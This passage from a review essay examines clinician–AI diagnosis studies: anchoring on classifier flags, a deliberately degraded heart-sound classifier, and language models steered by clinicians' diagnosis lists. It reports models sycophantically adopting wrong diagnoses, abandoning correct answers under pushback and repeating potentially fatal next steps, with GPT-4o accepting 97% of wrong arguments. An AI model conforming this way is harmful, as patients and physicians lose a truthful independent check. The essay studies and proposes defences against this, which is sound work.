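| Flagged findings marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only for findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the answer key is most reliable.

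The best evidence of anchoring comes from findings close to the 60% threshold. Findings at 58% and 61% confidence should look much alike on the X-ray, but only the one at 61% is flagged. Under concurrent use, radiologists marked 20% of findings just below the threshold as present and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% in the clinician-first order. Some of the clinician-first rise probably reflects real differences between the findings, because those radiologists had read the images without flags and changed very few answers afterward. The larger rise under concurrent use suggests that the flag itself influenced radiologists.

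Concurrent users were more swayed by the AI only on less serious findings. When the AI flagged one of these, they marked it as present 76% of the time, compared with 65% for those who committed first. For critical findings, which need immediate care, the rates were about equal (67% and 65%). Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into critical findings, but they planned this analysis only after seeing the results.

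The clinician-first radiologists were less swayed, but this is weak evidence that clinicians use advice to update a recorded judgment. They changed 70 of 10,560 answers, and they kept their first reading about 95% of the time when it conflicted with the AI's. Many spent little time on the AI's output. Only 52% of the flags were correct, so ignoring one was often reasonable, but a radiologist who barely looks at the advice will also resist correct flags. Fogliato and colleagues attribute the reluctance to change answers partly to the effort of reopening a finished analysis, and cite psychological research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision.

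When concurrent users marked a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they said they would want a colleague's opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% in the clinician-first order. Some participants never asked for a second opinion, so these rates depend heavily on a few people. Still, the difference suggests that early advice can prompt scrutiny, and that a physician who has already committed may feel less need to check.

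On the harm from wrong advice, the results lean toward the argument for committing first. When the AI was wrong, clinician-first radiologists were 4 points more accurate, and when it was right they were 2 points less accurate. If q is the share of cases in which the AI is right, committing first changes accuracy by

4(1 − q) − 2q

percentage points. This is positive only when q is below two thirds. An AI that is right 94% of the time, as this one was across all findings, would leave the clinician-first group about 1.6 points behind. The numbers are too rough for the exact threshold to mean much. The standard errors for accuracy under wrong advice were 2 and 4 points, so chance could easily produce the gap. The calculation also counts every error equally, whereas a hospital may accept slightly lower average accuracy to avoid a rare but dangerous mistake.

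Fogliato and colleagues estimated that their experiment had about a 60% chance of detecting a 1-point difference in agreement with the AI. They used one-sided tests for agreement and a lenient significance threshold of 0.1. Overall accuracy was also an insensitive measure because only 7% of the findings were present. A radiologist who marked every finding absent would have scored 93%, higher than either group.

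The experiment only indirectly tests the premise that committing makes people process the evidence. Fogliato and colleagues expected the extra step to slow the radiologists considerably, but the groups' mean times per image were 189 and 191 seconds. The clinician-first group may have examined the images more carefully and then saved time by skimming the AI's output, or it may have examined them no more carefully than the other group did.

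### A heart-sound classifier that failed by degrees

Schlicker and colleagues tested the argument with advice that got steadily worse. Between October 2023 and May 2024, they recruited 48 German-speaking participants. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 (37.5%) were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were more experienced doctors. Nearly half had no professional experience. On average, participants rated their skill at listening to hearts as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

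The task was to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with the help of what participants believed was a working AI. Schlicker and colleagues told them that it had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact the researchers had edited its recommendations to produce a fixed number of errors in each block of ten recordings:

| Block | Correct recommendations | Normal hearts called abnormal | Abnormal hearts called normal |
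|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 |

Half the participants followed a model-first order. They saw the model's recommendation, "normal" or "abnormal", then played the recording, which came with two visual displays of the sound, and classified it. The other half followed a clinician-first order. They played the recording, classified it and rated their confidence. Then they saw the recommendation, could replay the recording, and classified it again.

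Accuracy after advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Averaged over the four blocks, committing first made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.72). The two groups' accuracy did change differently across blocks (p = 0.037), but in the opposite direction from what Schlicker and colleagues had predicted. In the last block, the clinician-first group scored 52% and the model-first group 65%.

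These two scores measure something more specific than diagnostic skill. Let r be the share of recommendations that are correct, a the rate at which participants accept correct recommendations, and o the rate at which they override wrong ones. With only two possible answers, anyone who overrides a wrong recommendation is automatically right, so

accuracy = ra + (1 − r)o.

In the last block the classifier was always wrong (r = 0), so accuracy equaled o, the rate of overriding. The clinician-first group rejected the classifier's answer for about five recordings in ten, and the model-first group for six or seven. A participant who had realized the classifier was always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite answer every time, without listening to the recordings, while guessing would have produced a score of 50%.

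The equivalence does not hold for a differential diagnosis. A physician who rejects internal bleeding as the cause of the man's leg pain still has to choose among narrowed leg arteries, cholesterol embolism and anything else she can think of. A physician who has already thought of alternatives may have an advantage in making that choice, which a normal-or-abnormal task cannot reveal.

The 13-point gap is also uncertain. It amounts to little more than one recording per participant, and individual scores varied widely. The reported means and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 27 points. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that committing first strongly protects people against wrong advice, but much weaker reason to think that it makes them more vulnerable.

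The accuracy of the clinician-first group's first answers did not change significantly over the four blocks, so the group could classify the last ten recordings about as well as the earlier ones. This rules out fatigue as the main cause of its low final score. It also satisfies part of the premise about processing, because these participants had worked through the evidence well enough to reach a sound judgment, which many of them then abandoned. In the last block, a wrong first answer always matched the recommendation, which gave no reason to change it, so nearly all the revisions that affected the score must have been from right to wrong. The final accuracy of 52% implies a misleading rate of about 26% if 70% of the group's first answers were correct, and about 35% if 80% were.

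In the last block, Schlicker and colleagues paired the sound from one recording with the visual displays from another, as an extra sign that the system was failing badly. We therefore cannot attribute the block's results to the wrong recommendations alone. The clinician-first group gave its first answers with the same mismatched material, and the mismatch did not noticeably reduce their accuracy. But it may have affected how people treated the advice. Someone who hears a murmur but sees a display without one has reason to suspect the equipment, and equally to doubt her own ears and defer to the classifier. Clinician-first participants encountered this conflict before seeing the recommendation, so they may have been more ready to rely on the classifier to resolve it. To test that explanation, researchers would need a block in which the classifier was always wrong but the sound and displays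 matched.

### Why participants gave up correct answers

Few participants realized that the system had become less reliable. Only three people in each group mentioned it in their comments after the experiment. When the questionnaire asked directly about changes in the system, 10 of the 24 model-first participants and 8 of the 24 clinician-first participants reported a decline. The procedure never revealed the correct classification, so participants could notice the decline only from the mismatch or from growing disagreement with their own judgment. Clinician-first participants had an explicit record of that disagreement on every trial, yet they were no more likely to recognize the decline.

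Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants blamed themselves. In the clinician-first group, confidence in the first answer had fallen significantly by the third block, although accuracy had not. Trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth. On this reading, participants who had been told the system was 96% accurate took each disagreement with it as evidence of their own error, which made them more likely to yield the next time. That inference is sensible while the announced accuracy holds, but mistaken once the real accuracy drops and participants aren't told.

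The finding that confidence fell faster than trust should be interpreted cautiously, and Schlicker and colleagues describe their interpretation as tentative. Over the whole experiment, both fell by nearly the same amount on their five-point scales, confidence after advice from 3.39 to 3.04 and trust from 3.40 to 3.03. An early decline in trust was also harder to detect because participants differed much more from one another in trust than in confidence, and they rated trust only after every fifth recording.

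Committing first seemed to help the radiologists slightly and the heart-sound participants not at all. One possible explanation is expertise. The radiologists had a median of nine years of experience, while many of the heart-sound participants were beginners with little reason to insist on their own view. The interfaces also differed. The radiologists' first answers stood unless they chose to change them, whereas Schlicker and colleagues' participants had to classify each recording again after seeing the recommendation, which may have led them to reconsider every answer. Committing first may protect a physician mainly by making her first answer the default, in which case it will also preserve her mistakes.

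None of these classifier studies used a language model. The radiologists saw confidence levels and flags, and the heart-sound participants saw a single word. A language model gives several candidate diagnoses with reasons. Those reasons could help a physician catch a wrong diagnosis, because she can check them against the case and notice, for example, a fever that the patient never had. They could also make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive than the word "abnormal" would. The closest evidence from language models is incomplete. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders but did not measure how physicians responded to wrong diagnoses. In a trial in Lahore, physicians scored lower when the language model's advice contained planted errors, but all of them could consult the model freely, so the trial did not test the effect of committing first.

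### Explanations as another safeguard

An explanation might help physicians catch wrong advice that they cannot recognize from the advice itself, by showing what the advice is based on. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known medical test of this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, again with an image classifier. According to The Hospitalist, they recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023, and randomized 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 without.

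Each clinician read nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Two vignettes had no AI output and served as a baseline. In others, clinicians saw predictions from either a standard model or one the researchers had made systematically biased. Explanations of the predictions marked the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced them.

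With the standard model and its explanations, accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the baseline. With the biased model it fell 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not mitigate the loss. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Because a marked image shows only where a model found its signal, a clinician could benefit only by identifying the feature as bone density, recognizing that it has no bearing on pneumonia, and discounting the prediction.

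Other research on explanations is no more encouraging, although much of it does not address wrong advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced it. The gain from adding this explanation was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers included only cases in which the advice was correct, so an explanation that only made people more willing to agree would have looked helpful. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites earlier work in which more explanation sometimes made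 people worse at spotting a model's mistakes.

Explanations from language models raise the same concern. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, citations made physicians more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Physicians apparently took a citation as a sign of quality, but wrong answers can have citations too. An explanation protects against error only if wrong advice comes with a visibly worse explanation and the physician takes the time to notice.

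### Remaining reasons to assess first

Some experts recommend committing first despite the mixed evidence. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by W. Michael Brode, who advises physicians to form an assessment before consulting AI and asks developers to design their software to let physicians do so. Bihorac, a physician who teaches AI in medicine, is inclined to agree but cites the heart-sound experiment as a sign that committing first has limits, and considers the question of patient safety still open.

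Besides any protection from wrong advice, committing first may help physicians keep their diagnostic skill. An issue brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns of deskilling, in which clinicians who rely on automation for a long time become less able to do a task alone. It also describes the generation effect, the tendency to remember information better after producing it than after reading it. A physician who writes her own differential before seeing the model's keeps practicing the task and may remember the patient better. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that independent assessments could preserve diagnostic skill, though they would take some extra time, but their experiment was too short, at 40 recordings, to show this effect.

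A trial with medical students in China, which Bihorac also describes, complicates the argument about skill. The researchers randomized 496 fourth-year students and analyzed 389. Some could request answers from an AI, some had an AI that asked them to explain their reasoning but gave no answers, and some worked alone. A week after losing access to the tools, everyone diagnosed one difficult case. Of the students who had started with reasoning prompts alone, 24.6% got it right, compared with 14.4% of those who could request answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked alone. Students who worked unaided therefore learned no more than those with access to answers. The result rests on a single case, more than a fifth of the randomized students are missing from the analysis, and no group tried first and then consulted the AI, as Brode recommends. Still, it suggests that asking physicians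 to enter a first diagnosis may do little for their learning unless something then responds to what they wrote.

A stronger reason to commit first is that it leaves a record of the initial answer, which a hospital needs to measure correction and misleading rates. Schlicker and colleagues needed such a record to show that participants gave up sound judgments.

The record could also reveal a failing model that individual users overlook. Suppose physicians classify 75% of heart sounds correctly on their own, and their errors are unrelated to the classifier's. When the classifier is 90% reliable, the two disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens in 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90, or 30% of cases. When the classifier is always wrong, they disagree in 75%. Anyone monitoring a whole department's first answers would easily notice this jump, even if hardly any single physician did.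 Final answers would show it less clearly, because physicians who adopt the model's answer no longer disagree with it. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions at scale, and should share responsibility for doing so.

These benefits depend on physicians accepting the extra step. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, clinician-first radiologists rated the AI's contribution to their speed at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 among concurrent users, although the two groups took about the same time. They also seemed less willing to use such a tool in their daily work, but that difference could be due to chance. A physician who finds the step tedious can get past it by typing a single word, which would give the hospital no useful record and little evidence that the physician had thought about the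 case first.

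## How the clinician's answer changes the model's answer

A physician who commits to an answer first has her own view to defend, but the model can copy that answer if it is in the input. In the clinician-first arm of the Everett trial, GPT-4 wrote its supposedly independent list with the physician's answers already in its input. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied this effect, content steering, in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They count steering only where the model repeats more of the clinician's answer than it would have produced alone.

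Suppose the physician treating the 76-year-old man with leg pain gives the model her possible diagnoses, which are narrowed leg arteries, a pinched spinal nerve and internal bleeding. The model might have ranked cholesterol embolism first if given only the case. With her list in its input, it returns her three diagnoses and two others, neither of which is cholesterol embolism. She reads this as a second opinion that supports hers, although much of it repeats what she entered.

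Sycophancy is agreement with a user's stated view regardless of whether it is true. If a physician writes that she is sure of her diagnosis and the model replies that she is right, she can see that it is responding to her claim and discount the reply. Content steering is harder to detect because items from the clinician's list appear in the model's answer as its own analysis. It can also help, since the clinician's list may contain a correct diagnosis that the model would have missed. To measure content steering, researchers need to run the same case without the clinician's input, because two competent lists will share some items anyway.

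Clinicians probably often have the chance to steer a model's answer. The German trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* typically formed their own ideas about a patient before checking them with a model. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns of a loop in which a clinician's mistaken assumption shapes the model's answer, which then seems to confirm the assumption.

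### Overlapping lists in the Everett trial

The trial's system prompt instructed GPT-4 to complete its own analysis "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input". The facilitator noticed transcripts in which it apparently had not, so after the trial Everett and colleagues randomly sampled 29 encounters from each arm, all from the same two vignettes. They counted how many of a physician's three diagnoses appeared in the model's list. All three appeared in 48% of the clinician-first encounters and 3% of the model-first ones. Recommended next steps overlapped completely in 52% of the clinician-first encounters and 24% of the model-first ones.

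Physicians in the model-first arm had written nothing when the model answered. According to the methods section, Everett and colleagues compared the model's output in both arms with the initial answers of physicians in the clinician-first arm. The model-first figure of 3% is therefore how often GPT-4, given only the vignette, named all three diagnoses of a physician whose answers it never received. This is a better control than the model-first physicians' own lists, because those physicians wrote their lists after reading the model's output and could have copied from it.

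The percentages correspond to 14 encounters against one for diagnoses and 15 against seven for next steps. The gap for diagnoses is too large to attribute to chance, while the gap for next steps could be due to chance. But the sample covers only two of the six vignettes, and the researchers looked for the effect because they had already seen signs of it. They used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether two items matched.

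Lopez and colleagues later repeated the comparison on a larger scale, using answers that 28 physicians had given in the trial. They ran GPT-4o on all six vignettes, 20 times for each physician's answer, with and without that answer in the input. For the 67 answers they classed as adequate, the share of runs that matched at least three of the physician's diagnoses, normally the whole list, was 8.3% without the physician's answer and 79.4% with it.

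### Sixty-one cases with and without a clinician's list

For their main experiment, Lopez and colleagues used 61 case records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, which differed in the reasoning budget, the amount of computation a model may spend before it answers. Each configuration diagnosed every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

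- **Alone:** the model received only the vignette.
- **Expert input:** it also received a list of diagnoses that included the correct one, with appropriate next steps, both taken from the published discussion.
- **Deficient input:** it received the same list without the correct diagnosis, and with poor next steps.

In one case the patient had pernicious anemia, a disease in which the body cannot absorb enough vitamin B12. The expert input listed it among six possible diagnoses and included a suggestion to measure vitamin B12. The deficient input omitted it, and its proposed steps included high-dose steroids and sending the patient home with iron tablets. The system prompt came from the Everett trial and instructed the model not to mimic the clinician.

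Expert input made the model's lists much more like the clinician's. In the median configuration, the share of runs in which the model listed at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share in which it listed at least three of the clinician's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The effect varied greatly by configuration. The average share of the clinician's diagnoses that appeared in the model's list rose by 10.6 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro on its low reasoning setting and by 48.5 points for the non-reasoning version of Qwen3.

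Here, a model's answer counts as accurate if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere in its list. Expert input raised accuracy in all 21 configurations, by an average of 20.4 points and a range of 9.2 to 44.2. Deficient input lowered accuracy by an average of 5.4 points, with results ranging from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 29.8. The loss was statistically significant in 14 configurations. The table shows six configurations, and some of its figures combine results that Lopez and colleagues report separately for older and newer cases.

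| Configuration | Alone | Expert input | Deficient input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 44.5% | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.5% | 96.8% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extended reasoning | 70.5% | 89.8% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |

The model dropped the correct diagnosis merely because the clinician had not mentioned it, since the deficient input contained no argument against it. The prompt asked for three to seven diagnoses, and the clinician's suggestions may have filled the list. The poor next steps may also have led the model toward other diseases. Lopez and colleagues changed the diagnoses and the next steps together, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

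GPT-4o, LLaMA-3.3-70B, and the versions of Qwen3 and GPT-5 without reasoning account for about 60% of the total loss, and the other 17 configurations lost 2.6 points on average. Newer models have superseded all eight that the researchers tested between December 2025 and January 2026, which include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and both Gemini 3 models. The GPT-4 system in the Everett trial is even older.

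Later models still have this weakness, although the evidence is about patients' beliefs, not clinicians'. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. When a patient believed in a wrong diagnosis that resembled the right one, the models switched their leading diagnosis to it 32.1% of the time on average. When the patient named an invented disease, Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted it, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted it in 2.8% of cases, and the older Gemma-3-27B did so in 50%.

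Some models' training data may also have included the published cases, which would help those models keep the right diagnosis. Lopez and colleagues write that no model did significantly better on cases published before its training data ended, but their supplementary table marks Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an exception. Without extended reasoning, deficient input did not lower its score on the 31 older cases but lowered it by 7.5 points on the 30 newer ones (from 66.0% to 58.5%). Its small average loss may therefore understate how much deficient input would affect its diagnosis of a new patient.

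### What real physicians' mistakes did to GPT-4o

The researchers constructed the deficient lists for the journal cases, but physicians in the Everett trial supplied 25 real answers that lacked both the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. GPT-4o named the correct diagnosis in 96% of 500 runs without these answers and in 61% of runs with them.

Nearly all of the loss came from one vignette, on which nine of 14 physicians had given deficient answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on it fell from 90% (162 of 180 runs) to 2.2% (four of 180). A hospital would most want a second opinion on a case like this, where most physicians go wrong, but the physicians' answers removed almost all of that opinion's value. Difficult cases do not always have this effect. On another vignette, eight of 12 physicians gave deficient answers and GPT-4o still named the right diagnosis every time.

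Research on sycophancy would not have predicted the collapse. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), an analysis of 103,939 replies from eight language models, found that models rarely gave up their answers to hard questions they could reliably solve, and GPT-4o could usually solve this vignette alone. But the users in that study openly pressed the models to accept a particular answer, whereas the physicians' lists only left out a diagnosis. A model that resists open pressure may still be vulnerable to content steering.

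### Why the gain partly reflects copying

The correct diagnosis was always on the expert list, so a program that copied the whole list would have scored 100% without using any information about the patient. The 20.4-point gain from expert input therefore does not mean that the models reasoned that much better.

Models did not appear to adopt the correct diagnosis more readily than the clinician's other suggestions, which is the pattern indiscriminate copying would produce. After expert input, Qwen3 without reasoning named the correct diagnosis 44.2 points more often and the clinician's diagnoses in general 48.5 points more often. For Gemini 3 Pro on its low setting, the increases were about 10 and 10.6 points. This is only a rough test, because a diagnosis that the model already named in most runs had less room to rise.

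There is also evidence that the models distinguished, to some extent, between the diagnoses on the clinician's list. Expert input significantly increased the share of runs that ranked the correct diagnosis first, again in all 21 configurations. A model that copied the clinician's list in order would often have ranked it lower, as in the anemia case, where the clinician listed it second. Recognizing the right disease in a list may be easier than thinking of it, for models as well as physicians. Lopez and colleagues conclude that the gain reflects both better reasoning and copying, and that their design cannot show how much each contributed.

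### Harmful next steps

The deficient input also contained 246 next steps that could have harmed the patient. Clinicians graded each step by the worst harm it could cause, on a World Health Organization scale from mild to death. Lopez and colleagues counted how many of these steps each configuration repeated in at least one of its 20 runs.

| Potential harm | GPT-4o | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning |
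|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 89.8% | 59.3% | 39.0% |
| Moderate | 87.9% | 48.5% | 34.3% |
| Severe | 90.2% | 37.7% | 31.1% |
| Death | 77.8% | 25.9% | 11.1% |

In 14 of the 21 configurations, repetition fell steadily as the potential harm increased. Even so, GPT-4o repeated most of the steps that could have killed the patient.

These rates are higher than a physician would see in ordinary use, because she normally sees one run instead of 20. They also include steps the model would sometimes have suggested without the clinician's input. Adding that input raised Gemini 3 Pro's average overlap with the harmful steps by at most half a percentage point, so content steering explains little of the rates in its column. It raised GPT-4o's average overlap by 34.2 points.

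### Corrigibility and resilience

A physician may also argue with the model after it has answered. To simulate this, Lopez and colleagues took runs in which the model's list contained the correct diagnosis and asked the model to choose the most likely diagnosis from the list. A simulated clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. In the anemia case, the wrong diagnosis was an immune disease that destroys red blood cells, and the clinician cited five findings to support it, including a mildly enlarged spleen.

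Corrigibility is the share of initially wrong choices that the model corrected after the argument for the right diagnosis. Resilience is the share of initially correct choices that the model kept after the argument against them. These measures resemble the correction and misleading rates with the roles reversed, except that resilience counts the right answers a model keeps instead of those it loses.

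| Configuration | Corrigibility | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 3% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86% | 54% |
| GPT-5, reasoning variants | 26–28% | 93–94% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 12% | 93% |

GPT-4o accepted every correct argument, which would be an excellent result if corrigibility were the only measure. But it also accepted 97% of the wrong ones, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the physician was right. The reasoning variants of GPT-5 rarely accepted a wrong argument, though they rejected nearly three quarters of the correct ones. Their agreement was better evidence, because they accepted correct arguments about four times as often as wrong ones. That ratio is approximate, since the cases a model first gets wrong are likely to be harder than those it gets right.

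Giving reasons for a wrong diagnosis made one model more likely to abandon the correct one and another less likely. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of runs when the clinician supported the wrong one with findings, and in 16.5% when the clinician only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 42.9% of runs with findings and 73.9% without. Physicians therefore cannot rely on one style of argument to get an independent check from every model.

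### Stated uncertainty, reasoning budgets and voting

Lopez and colleagues tested remedies that a hospital could apply without retraining a model. One was to precede the clinician's list with a statement beginning "I am not confident in my diagnostic reasoning for this case". They tried it on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Without the statement, deficient input had lowered these models' scores by 10.4, 3.2 and 2.9 points, respectively. With it, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the loss, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 73.0%, slightly above the 70.5% it scored alone. All three still gained from expert input, which suggests that the statement made them more selective about the clinician's list but did not make them ignore it.

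Besides expressing doubt, the statement asked for an unbiased analysis unaffected by the clinician's reasoning, so the experiment does not show that uncertainty alone was responsible. The supplementary example of this remedy prints the expert list where the deficient one should be. This is probably a mistake in the table only, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 90% when it did receive expert lists.

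The remedy was less reliable for ranking and for the most dangerous advice. When the input was deficient, the statement raised the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the correct diagnosis first from 35.9% to 43.0%, but it did little or nothing for the other two models. Lopez and colleagues also tried a system prompt that described the user as inexperienced, and then the statement and prompt together. Across the three strategies, GPT-5 repeated between 37.0% and 51.9% of potentially fatal steps at least once, compared with 40.7% without them.

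Lopez and colleagues recommend interfaces that ask clinicians to flag their uncertainty. Such interfaces would miss physicians who are confident but wrong. Designers could instead add a statement of uncertainty to every request automatically, since the statement did not reduce the benefit of expert lists.

A larger reasoning budget also helped some models. Pooling the results for older and newer cases gives the following losses from deficient input for GPT-5:

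| GPT-5 reasoning setting | Loss in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Minimal | 5.5 |
| Low | 4.4 |
| Medium | 2.8 |
| High | 1.7 |

Qwen3 lost 11.7 points without reasoning and 3.9 with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent trend, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing in either setting. Extra reasoning takes more time and money, and it may make a model harder to correct. GPT-5's corrigibility was 86% without reasoning and about 26% with it, but part of that difference may be because the researchers used a separate chat version of GPT-5 for the setting without reasoning.

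Majority voting runs the same request many times and keeps only the next steps that recur in more than half of the runs. Across all 21 configurations, it reduced the average share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, and the share of severe ones from 41.0% to 9.7%. It also discarded 20.5% of the helpful steps that expert clinicians had suggested. It worked poorly for the models that copied most consistently, such as GPT-4o, which still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps.

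These reductions exaggerate the benefit over ordinary use, because the figures before voting count a step if it appeared in any of 20 runs, and a physician who asks once would see fewer steps. Voting can even make a physician more likely to see a particular dangerous step. If a model suggests the step in 70% of its runs, a physician who asks once has a 30% chance of not seeing it, but voting will almost always keep it.

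### Having the model answer before it receives the clinician's list

All these remedies leave the clinician's list in the model's input and try to limit its effect. A language model generates its text from everything in the input, including any part it is told to disregard. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found a similar problem outside medicine, where earlier scores influenced models grading texts. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect, though the researchers tried them with only one model on one task.

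The alternative is a two-pass design, in which the software controls what the model receives:

1. The physician enters the facts of the case and writes her own diagnoses in a separate field, which the software does not yet send.
2. The software sends the facts alone and saves the model's list.
3. In a second request, it sends the facts and both lists, and asks the model to compare them.

When the model answers from the case alone, the physician's list of diagnoses cannot influence its first answer. For models that readily conform, Lopez and colleagues advise clinicians to obtain the model's list before entering their own reasoning. The physician can still commit to a diagnosis first, because the software can withhold the model's list until she has recorded her own diagnosis.

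The first pass gives up the 20.4-point gain from expert input, but the physician loses less than this suggests, because a diagnosis the model copied from her list was already on it. Let h be the share of cases in which her list contains the correct diagnosis, and b the share of the remaining cases in which the model's list does. At least one of the two lists then contains it in a share

h + (1 − h)b

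of cases. Take h = 0.60 and use GPT-4o's accuracy from the table above for b. If the model answers from the case alone, b is 0.566 and the two lists together cover 83% of cases. If it receives her list, b is 0.268 and they cover 71%. With the average loss of 5.4 points, the difference would be only about 2 points. The calculation assumes that a model does as well on the cases she misses as on the others, which is probably too optimistic. Separate answers also make it informative when the two lists agree.

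The clinician's answer can still sway the model on its second pass. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) put false claims to five open-weight models in 1.2 million trials based on 500 medical questions. When the false claim came with the question, 2.5% of replies endorsed it. When the user raised it after the model had answered correctly, 7.0% of replies abandoned the correct answer, and the odds of this were 2.6 times as high if the user claimed to be a physician as they were for a layperson. The two percentages measure somewhat different events, and Ping and colleagues note that an earlier study using the same collection of questions found the opposite pattern. Still, answering first clearly does not prevent a model from abandoning its answer. The software should therefore display the saved list unchanged, so the physician can see any diagnosis the model later drops.

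Lopez and colleagues also warn that anchoring can return whenever a system combines the clinician's and the model's reasoning. Their runs without clinician input show what the model would produce on a first pass, but they did not test the full sequence with physicians. The oral radiology study also proposes recording both judgments before sharing either, as a hypothesis for future research.

The design also does not remove the physician's influence from the case description. If she writes that the 76-year-old has "claudication", the usual term for leg pain caused by narrowed arteries, she has suggested her diagnosis without listing it. If she leaves out his kidney results, the model cannot use them. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* advises users to state the question instead of their preferred answer, which is difficult when that preference has already determined what they noticed and wrote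 down.

Software might remove some of this influence by rewriting the description before the model diagnoses the patient. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that all 12 models it tested were less accurate when the same facts came in a patient's words instead of a clinician's. A model could reason better after restating the account in clinical language, even if telling it to ignore the patient's way of speaking made little difference. A similar step could turn "claudication" back into "pain in the calves when he walks", but it could not supply a laboratory result that the physician never entered.

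## Comparing two answers formed independently

In the two-pass design, the software locks the physician's diagnosis and the model's before either has access to the other's. The interface then shows where they agree and differ, as in the synthesis view that Everett and colleagues used. Because neither diagnosis can be copied from the other, agreement is stronger evidence for a diagnosis than it was in that trial's clinician-first arm.

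The software also needs a rule for when two answers count as the same. If any overlap between two lists of five diagnoses counts as agreement, agreement will be common and will mean little. The simplest strict rule compares one diagnosis each from the physician and the model, and counts agreement only if they are the same disease.

### What agreement is worth

Let the clinician be right with probability h and the model with probability a. Assume for now that the two make errors independently, so that whether one is right has no bearing on whether the other is. Each case then has one of three outcomes:

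- Both are right, with probability ha. They agree, because only one diagnosis is correct.
- Exactly one is right. They disagree.
- Both are wrong, with probability (1 − h)(1 − a). They agree only if they name the same wrong disease, which happens in a share q of these cases.

The chance that an agreed answer is right is the first kind of agreement divided by all agreement:

ha / [ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)q].

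In 1,000 cases with h = 0.6, a = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the physician and the model are both right in 480 and both wrong in 80. They name the same wrong disease in 16 of those 80. They therefore agree in 496 cases and are right in 480 of them, or 97%, compared with 80% for the model's answer alone.

Now suppose the model copies the physician's answer in half the cases, whether or not it is right, and answers independently in the rest. In the 500 copied cases they always agree, and the physician is right in 300. In the other 500 they agree in 248 and are right in 240. Agreed answers are therefore right in 540 of 748 cases, or 72%. The physician now sees agreement in three quarters of her cases instead of half, so the display looks more reassuring even though agreement is less reliable. If the physician instead copies the model half the time, as she might in a model-first order, an agreed answer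 is right in 86% of cases, because the copied answers then come from the model, which is more accurate.

Even without copying, the physician's and the model's errors are not independent, because some cases are hard for everyone and both work from the same description, which may omit the decisive finding. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 cases are deceptive. The physician is right in 15% of these and the model in 35%, compared with 65% and 85% of the other 900, so their overall accuracies are still 60% and 80%. If two wrong answers still match 20% of the time in both groups, an agreed answer is right 96% of the time, almost as often as before.

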